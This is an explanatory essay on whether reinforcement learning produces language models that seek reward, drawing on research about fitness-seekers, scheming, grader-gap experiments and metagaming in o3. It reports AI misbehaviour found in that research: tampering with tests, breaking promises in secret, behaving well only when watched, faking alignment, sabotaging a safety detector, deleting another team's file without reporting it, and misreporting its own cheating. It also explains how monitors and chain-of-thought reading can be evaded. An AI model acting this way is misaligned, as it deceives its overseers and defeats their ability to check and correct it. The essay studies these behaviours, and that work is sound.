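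Steve Byrnes, who studies learning in brains and machines, defended a weaker version of Turner's claim. In an agent's first few examples, reward and task completion may always occur together, so the agent may come to want either one or both. If it happens to want to complete the task, and later understands how training works, it may avoid trying actions that would change what it wants, as a person might decide never to try an addictive drug.

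Lukas Finnveden replied that this is plausible if reward and task differ only when the agent seizes control of the reward process, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. When human raters supply the reward, an agent can nearly always earn a little more by working out what the rater will like. In CoinRun, the coin was almost always at the end of the level, whereas a rater's small biases could affect almost every answer. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less.

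Exploration still limits Christiano's argument. Suppose a trick takes 300 exact actions in a row, and the agent has an even chance of getting each one right. It would find the trick by luck about once in 10⁹⁰ games, so reward for the trick would never change the weights. But an agent that already reasons about reward could find the trick by planning, and a pretrained language model may have read about similar tricks.

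#### Reward as the common factor

Varied training can make reward-seeking more likely. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to remove many of the accidental correlates of reward, although some may remain. An agent trained only to pick up trash in a blue room can do well by pursuing trash, cans or blue walls. None of those goals would work across mazes, poems and computer programs, but finding out what earns reward in each task and doing it would.

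Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, all equally common. A habit that helps with mazes is useful in 1% of training, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could be useful in all of it. Turner had noticed this too, and replied that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do each rewarded activity.

The advantage also shrinks once an agent has learned a good habit for every task. The critic's reward estimates are then high, so a general motive gets little reinforcement if it only leads to what the agent would do anyway. It gets the most reinforcement on unfamiliar tasks, for which the agent has no habit. Training that keeps adding new kinds of task should therefore favour reward-seeking more than long training on a fixed set.

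Even then, "reward" could mean several things. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, treats it as natural to expect goals close to reward on the current episode, the stretch of behaviour that training scores as a unit. But an agent might care about the sensor readings, the rater's opinion or the number in a database. These agree in ordinary training but could lead to very different behaviour in situations where they don't.

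### What evolution shows

Both sides appeal to evolution because it is the clearest known case of a simple selection process producing general intelligence. Turner uses it to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but most people don't know what that is, and those who do rarely donate eggs or sperm to increase it. His critics use evolution to show that selection can produce agents that plan, even though selection itself doesn't plan.

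These two points are compatible. Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that selection must produce an agent that wants whatever it selects for, but it doesn't show how often selection does produce one. Evolution is also a weak comparison for language models in one important respect, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have strengthened a desire for it. A language model has read about reward, raters and training before reinforcement learning begins. Richard Ngo, one of Turner's critics, argues that a sufficiently intelligent policy will have the concept of reward anyway, and that if reward becomes a strong means to its goals, it could plausibly become a goal as well.

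People also learn from reward during their own lives, and Turner relies on this comparison as much as on evolution. He thinks people come to care about things such as their dogs, and avoid wireheading because it would make them stop caring. He concedes that some people value pleasure for its own sake, and guesses that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. Christiano thinks the comparison is poor evidence either way, because much more than reinforcement learning seems to shape human desires. Fear of death, for example, is hard to explain as the result of rewards a person has received.

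### Three motives that fit the same training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research with help from Buck Shlegeris, asks which motives would cause an agent to act in ways that training strengthens. Mallen counts as a motive any pattern in the network that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result, however narrow.

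Suppose a coding agent earns one point for each of ten tests its program passes. One test is wrong and fails every correct program, and the agent can edit the test file. A correct program scores 9, or 10 if the agent also edits the faulty test. Training therefore makes editing more likely, whatever the agent's reason for doing it.

An agent might edit a failing test for at least three reasons. It might want a high score, or something closely tied to one, for its own sake. Mallen calls such agents fitness-seekers, and reward-seekers are the main example. The agent might instead have a long-term goal unrelated to programming and edit the test because a low score could lead training to change that goal, which Mallen calls scheming. Or it might have a patchwork of habits, including editing failing tests, that together earn a high score without any general aim. An agent that only wanted to give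 the user a correct program would leave the test alone or report it, and would score lower.

All three kinds of agent edit the test in training, but they would behave differently later:

| Motive | Developers openly offer full marks for sabotage | The agent checks the work of a copy that tries to switch off oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A high score for its own sake | Takes the offer | Reports the copy, if reporting earns a better score |
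| A long-term goal | Refuses, so that developers keep using it | Stays silent, if it expects to get away with it |
| A patchwork of habits | Depends on which habits the offer sets off | Depends on how it learned to check work |

The patchwork agent is the hardest to predict. It might edit a user's tests after release, even when nobody is scoring the work, but it is unlikely to carry out a complicated plan unlike anything in its training.

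#### Which motive training would produce

Motives that lead to the same actions get the same training scores, so Mallen considers what else might determine which one an agent learns. A single motive that covers every task may be simpler for a network to represent than hundreds of habits, but habits are quicker to apply. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which some people take as a reason to expect scheming. A commenter objected that such counting means little unless we know which goals neural networks learn easily.

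Scheming also needs an extra step of reasoning, from the long-term goal to the usefulness of a good score. If the agent only pursues the score in training, it may lose that step and become a reward-seeker. Mallen notes that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to the behaviour they learned from text in pretraining.

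Developers also select among models when they test them and decide which to release. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, also by Mallen, argues that this could make things worse. If developers notice that an agent wants reward and train that behaviour away, they may end up with an agent that wants to remain in use. This agent would give up reward to avoid detection, and if it ever became able to take control from people, it might do so to keep them from replacing it.

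The same essay argues that an agent's incentive to seize power depends on how long it thinks an episode lasts. An agent that cares only about its score on one short programming task would have no time to gain anything by seizing power. If it treated its whole deployment as one long task, seizing power could become a way to get a high score.

#### What the model leaves out

Mallen calls the model useful mainly for the short to medium term, and says the most important thing it leaves out is reflection. An agent that can think at length about its goals may change them, and Mallen says this might be the main influence on what AI systems end up wanting. Suppose an agent mostly wants a high score on the current task but also has a slight preference about the distant future. It has no reason to preserve its desire for a score beyond the task, but it does have a reason to preserve its preference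 about the future, so that preference may win out even if training barely strengthened it.

An agent with far more options might also find that "reward" no longer has a clear meaning, because an agent that controlled the whole reward process could set the number to anything. In such cases, a motive's high score in training may be a poor guide to what the agent does next.

The order of events in training could matter too. An agent that loses reward the first few times it edits a test may never try a subtler edit that would have been rewarded. The model treats training as comparing motives by the actions they lead to, so it doesn't capture these effects of order well. It also doesn't cover the possibility that capable AI systems will help design their successors' motives in detail.

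### A teaching signal and a thing worth wanting

Philosophers and psychologists face a version of the same problem when they use reinforcement learning to explain people. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls it the puzzle of reward in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). In these explanations, reward has to be both a simple signal that teaches the learner and what the learner is ultimately trying to get.

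Reward's teaching role is easiest to see in temporal-difference learning, which is how a critic learns. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese. If it didn't expect the cheese, it raises its estimate of the reward that follows the sound. Once it can predict the cheese perfectly from the sound, it stops learning. Neuroscientists have found that the activity of dopamine cells follows a similar pattern.

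One option is to identify reward with inborn signals from things such as food, sex and injury. These signals can drive learning, but they make poor ultimate aims. If they were our ultimate aims, love and science would be worthwhile only as ways to trigger them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that did so. Another option is to identify reward with achieving the goals a person has acquired, such as their children's happiness. These goals are worth wanting, but people seem to learn them, and explaining that learning would require some earlier target.

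De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to get more of that quantity rather than more reward signals. He compares this to sight, where signals from the retina help someone judge how far away an object is, but the person isn't trying to see the signals. On this account, a faked reward is like an optical illusion, which people learn to disregard once they know where it comes from. People can also revise their estimates of value by thinking, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

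On this account, ordinary temporal-difference learning can still reach the right values if the signals are correct on average. It fails if, for example, healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that we can't fully identify a person's values with either the expected value of actions or the reward of outcomes.

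The proposal shares Turner's view that a signal can train an agent without being its goal, but adds a stable hidden target that the agent represents, which Turner's argument doesn't need. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, since it would only be misleading itself. That is a reason to try to build such an agent, but it isn't evidence that policy-gradient training produces one, because the update makes rewarded actions more likely without any inference about what the reward is evidence of.

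### What evidence would tell the motives apart

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that training on reward can produce an agent that wants reward, but doesn't have to. They disagree about how likely this is. A high score in training can't settle that, because an agent with any of the motives in the coding example would earn the same score.

Based on Turner's definition, developers could test whether an agent wants reward by giving it a choice between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. The agent would have to understand the choice and believe it was real. Even then, an agent that took the reward might want reward itself or might only want to avoid retraining.

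Developers could distinguish reward-seeking from habit by changing what the grader rewards and telling the agent about the change. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggested rewarding an arbitrary or unwanted behaviour and seeing whether the agent adopts it. A reward-seeker should switch as soon as it learns the new rule, while an agent driven by a collection of habits should change only gradually, as training updates accumulate. The information about the grader would have to conflict with the user's request, because otherwise an agent that simply follows instructions would switch as well.

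Mallen proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an agent a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour, or even control of its own training inside a sealed system. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects developers to train away its reward-seeking afterwards. An agent that wants to stay in use or has a long-term goal should refuse, so developers can't tell from a refusal whether an agent is one of these or has good intentions. The agent may also suspect a trick. If developers train against the agents that accept, they may teach later ones to disbelieve the offer.

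In Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who expects powerful AI systems to learn to pursue reward by default, describes a result that would count against that view. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. They would then reward it for using that ability, for example by approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would do something else, such as approach purple ones. Cotra expects most people to think such results would be very hard to produce.

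The experiments on goal misgeneralization come close to Cotra's, but in most of them the unwanted behaviour earned as much reward in training as the intended one. Cotra's experiment is more demanding because the model would have to pass up reward it could get in training. Even if researchers found no model that did this, that would show only that models learn to earn the available reward, not whether they do so from habit or because they want reward.

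## Do language models trained with reinforcement learning seek reward?

Language models often cheat on the tasks they train on. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write the expected answers into their programs to pass automated tests, or tamper with the tests. Some do this even while discussing an instruction not to.

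Cheating of this kind is reward hacking, which is a behavior, while reward-seeking is a motive. A reward-seeking model picks an action because it believes the grader (whatever scores its work) will reward it. Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) illustrate reward hacking without reward-seeking with the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". Reward could have built up this habit, as it did the CoastRunners boat's circling, without the model thinking about graders.

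OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, gives an example of the reverse. A version of OpenAI's model o3 was answering questions under an instruction not to run code. In its written reasoning, the model considered running code anyway, decided that whoever was monitoring the conversation would see it, and obeyed the instruction. It might have behaved differently if it had thought nobody was watching.

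### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

One proposed test for reward-seeking is to tell a model what the grader now rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and his colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable. Capable models may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

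The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model's weights. They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, memos and academic papers set in fictional worlds. In one such world, OpenAI's graders give higher scores to Python programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, instead of ordinary loops. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described only what graders and people prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

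Teaching a single belief was not enough. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using list comprehensions. A model that learns what the grader likes could likewise assume that users want the same thing. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, the lawmakers behind an invented European law.

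The researchers trained two copies of the same model, with the preferences swapped between them. Writing G for the grader, D for the opposing party, f for a feature such as list comprehensions and ¬f for its opposite, they defined

grader gap = rate of f when (G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate of f when (G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Suppose the copy that believes the grader likes comprehensions uses them in 70% of its programs, and the copy that believes users like them and the grader likes loops uses them in 25%. The grader gap is the difference, 45 percentage points. A model that followed users equally strongly would have a gap of −45. A model that uses comprehensions 90% of the time, whatever anyone prefers, would have a gap of 0.

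A gap in percentage points understates the effect when a feature is already very common or very rare. An 8-point increase from 90% to 98% changes the odds from 9:1 to 49:1, while the same increase from 50% to 58% changes them only from 1:1 to about 1.4:1. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore used the difference in log odds, which is about 1.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

### Checking the measure

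Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose motives they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. On list comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

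The method did less well on three harder sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way. Training shifted the gap towards users, but the researchers think it was too weak to reverse the lean. The measure is therefore better for comparing versions of one model than for determining whether a given model leans towards users or the grader.

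The other check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks where any accepted solution earned reward. Both had learned to tamper with the test files. On list comprehensions, the average grader gap over the three opposing parties rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi less deeply.

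The 86 points are hard to explain as a narrow habit, because editing test files has nothing to do with how a program builds a list, and the documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned. Training on cheating seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. How widely such training generalises seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that gpt-oss models readily extended their hacking to exploits they had not practised, whereas Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

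### Siding with the grader during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of o3, which are versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI saved these four at different points in a long stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three aspects of coding style, six pairs of opposing parties and two directions of preference. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks.

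The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or European law. The gaps in pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. If later checkpoints had just learned all the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

The rise varied by task. On the short Python exercises, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was at least 99% for every opponent. On programming tasks that included a moral dilemma, the estimated probability that the model had moved towards the grader and away from users was only 17%.

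#### When the grader rewards honesty

Coding style has no moral importance, so Højmark and his colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model needed administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and a supervisor would grant them only if the model promised never to use that tool. It could finish the task only by breaking its promise. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

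| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could avoid penalties by falsifying an official report, produced a similar pattern. In one transcript from the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, then made the promise and broke it without telling anyone. The researchers say they chose such transcripts as illustrations.

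The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. One plausible reading is that the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, since its training had mostly worked that way.

### How much the grader gap can show

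The beliefs in the experiment are artificial, as a commenter on the LessWrong post about *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* pointed out. Few people would expect a company's executives to issue a strict policy on quotation marks, and a sensible model might not take such a policy seriously. The commenter also suggested that training might only strengthen concepts the model learned in pretraining, such as "test" and "evaluator", because they help it produce rewarded answers.

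On that view, the model may side with the grader partly because it recalls the grader more easily. In one published transcript consistent with this, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks, but not that the leadership preferred double ones, and wrote single ones. The model followed what it thought the grader rewarded but did not knowingly choose the grader over its developers, whereas in the promise transcript it did. Højmark and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rising gap, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, and concluded that none was adequate.

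The researchers also list limitations of their study. The trend comes from one training run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short, and the model often failed to use what it had learned from the documents. A gap of zero on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. Training on the documents could also have changed the model in ways that nobody checked. Future models may detect that a belief has been planted in them.

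The same LessWrong reader expected safety training to make models favour OpenAI's leadership, and the o3 checkpoints had not yet had any. But the finished gpt-oss-120b had already been through safety training when its gap on list comprehensions averaged 33 points. The early o3 checkpoints also show that a capable model can be much less sensitive to graders. It is unclear how far safety training reduces that sensitivity, and the evidence from models' written reasoning is mixed.

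### Thinking about the grader

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of its task's scenario. For example, a model asked to write a safety log is metagaming if it wonders whether a program will search the log for keywords.

Metagaming is broader than reward-seeking in one respect, because a model can think about its graders and then ignore them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training, in tests of alignment and of engineering ability. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. On the report-falsification task, metagaming rose steadily while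 the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply writing more.

The increase also depended on the incentives in the task. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the model learned that a high score would prevent OpenAI from releasing it, and in another, that a low score would. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased substantially during training only in the first version.

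Successful reward hacking remained very rare in this part of o3's training, so the model did not need a history of rewarded cheating to start reasoning about graders. We would expect this if working out what earns reward is useful across many kinds of task, as Ngo and colleagues had argued before these experiments.

#### After safety training

OpenAI then gave the model safety training and released it. The table compares the last capabilities checkpoint with the released o3 on three tests:

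| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misbehaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a report | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Falsification almost disappeared, and so did the reasoning about graders. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may still act on thoughts about graders that it no longer writes down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. In the test that used deliberately bad scores, both the reasoning and the misbehaviour became more common.

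In ordinary use, metagaming appears to be rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

### Why written reasoning is a poor measure

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is the simplest way to find out whether it seeks reward, but this misses some cases. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of those actions must therefore have come without any written thought about grading.

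Reasoning that does mention graders can be hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever it imagined was judging it. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI" in five of the tests. A search for the word "grader" would have missed these passages. The model used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, so the researchers often couldn't tell which one it thought it was in.

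Models that reason about reward don't always act on that reasoning. o3 often considered what its graders might want, then misbehaved in ways its reasoning did not clearly explain. In one test, reasoning about oversight became much more common during training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started.

Developers who respond by penalising models for mentioning graders could make the problem worse, because a model can comply by leaving those thoughts out of its chain of thought. OpenAI also says in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

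### Looking inside the model

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in its models' internal activity and reports the results in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Højmark and colleagues summarise several of them.

Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it.

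Anthropic used probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to show that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes training tasks that are easy to exploit from those that are harder. During training, this distinction grew sharper and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders increased. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern linked to graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the pattern was probably not just a by-product.

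The commenter on LessWrong quoted further passages from the Fable 5 card that qualify the finding. Most of the awareness looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work, though in some cases the model seemed to be deliberately trying to satisfy the grader. Suppressing this awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. The awareness was also less active in ordinary use than in training. When Anthropic made training tasks look more like ordinary use, some of the model's coding habits changed substantially while its grader awareness fell only modestly, so something besides that awareness was also driving those habits.

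Habit could explain much of these results. A model could know that its program will be graded, and write comments in the style graders like, without seeking a high grade. The promise task is harder to explain by habit alone, because the same checkpoint from late in training kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed about the grader.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the main one. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat, as expected.

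The model also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned with its developers. In one sample of its reasoning, it named hacking Anthropic's servers as its real objective and made up a harmless answer for the user. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. They had not trained or instructed it to do any of this.

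Training on human preferences in ordinary chats made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as a programming agent. A developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

A model that wants only a high score has no obvious reason to sabotage safety research, so such sabotage looks different from the responsiveness to graders that Højmark and colleagues measured in Redwood's reward hackers. Training on an action may make the assistant more like the sort of character who would do it, which is the explanation Marks and colleagues gave for models that wrote insecure code. The two groups used different models and looked for different things, so a single model might show both effects.

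The hints also matter because the researchers used them to make sure that the model knew how to cheat, while in normal training a model may not find the exploit. Successful hacking was rare in o3's capabilities training, and when Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on the model after that training, they found none of the misbehaviour.

#### Permission to cheat

Anthropic's researchers found that they could limit the spread by preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was allowed. With this last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour fell dramatically. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating led to far more misbehaviour.

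The result makes sense because a policy-gradient update makes a rewarded answer more probable after the prompt that led to it. Suppose a model exploits a test and gets a reward of 1, once after a prompt that allows the exploit and once after a prompt that forbids it. The reward is the same, and the program can be identical, but the first update strengthens using an exploit that the instructions allow, while the second strengthens breaking a rule to get a result. How the model responds to new prompts depends on which of these it has learned.

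A model can learn different things from the same action and the same reward. This is also why a stern warning against an exploit can backfire. A model that has already found the exploit will still use it, and each reward then trains the model to disobey.

A model trained with inoculation prompting still learns the exploit, and someone has to know which exploits to permit. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model can still behave badly elsewhere, citing Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can leave misbehaviour hidden until some feature of the context triggers it. Anthropic says it already uses the technique.

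### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan started publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report it.

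In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across all 25 scenarios. The other rates in the table come from reports of the same results in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
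| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 did best but still cheated 11% of the time, and the next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 earlier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Those rates varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after pretraining.

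#### What a cheating rate says about motive

A high rate of cheating doesn't show that a model wants reward, because some of the cheating may be a misunderstanding. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to them and called them wrong less than half the time. Even when they described what they had done, they often described it as allowed. MIRI cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes came with an explicit written rationale, which suggested to Thaman that models often see an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

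Habit can also produce cheating. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu AI, on finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. No rule forbade this. When Irregular told the model not to write out remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers.

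Irregular calls the violations reward hacking. But GLM-5.3 also relied on memory when nothing forbade it, so the model may have been doing what it usually does rather than working out that a correct answer would score well. Irregular warns that rewarding such answers in training could teach a model to ignore instructions, whatever the model's original reason for giving them.

A low cheating rate is just as ambiguous. A model that doesn't cheat may want to do the task properly, may never have learned how to cheat, or may expect to be caught. It may also want to stay in use, like some of the fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, worries that training can teach models to evade monitors, and a model that hides its cheating well will also get a low rate.

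The late o3 checkpoint shows how little a single rate can reveal. Someone who tested only the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen few broken promises and could not have known that its honesty depended on that belief.
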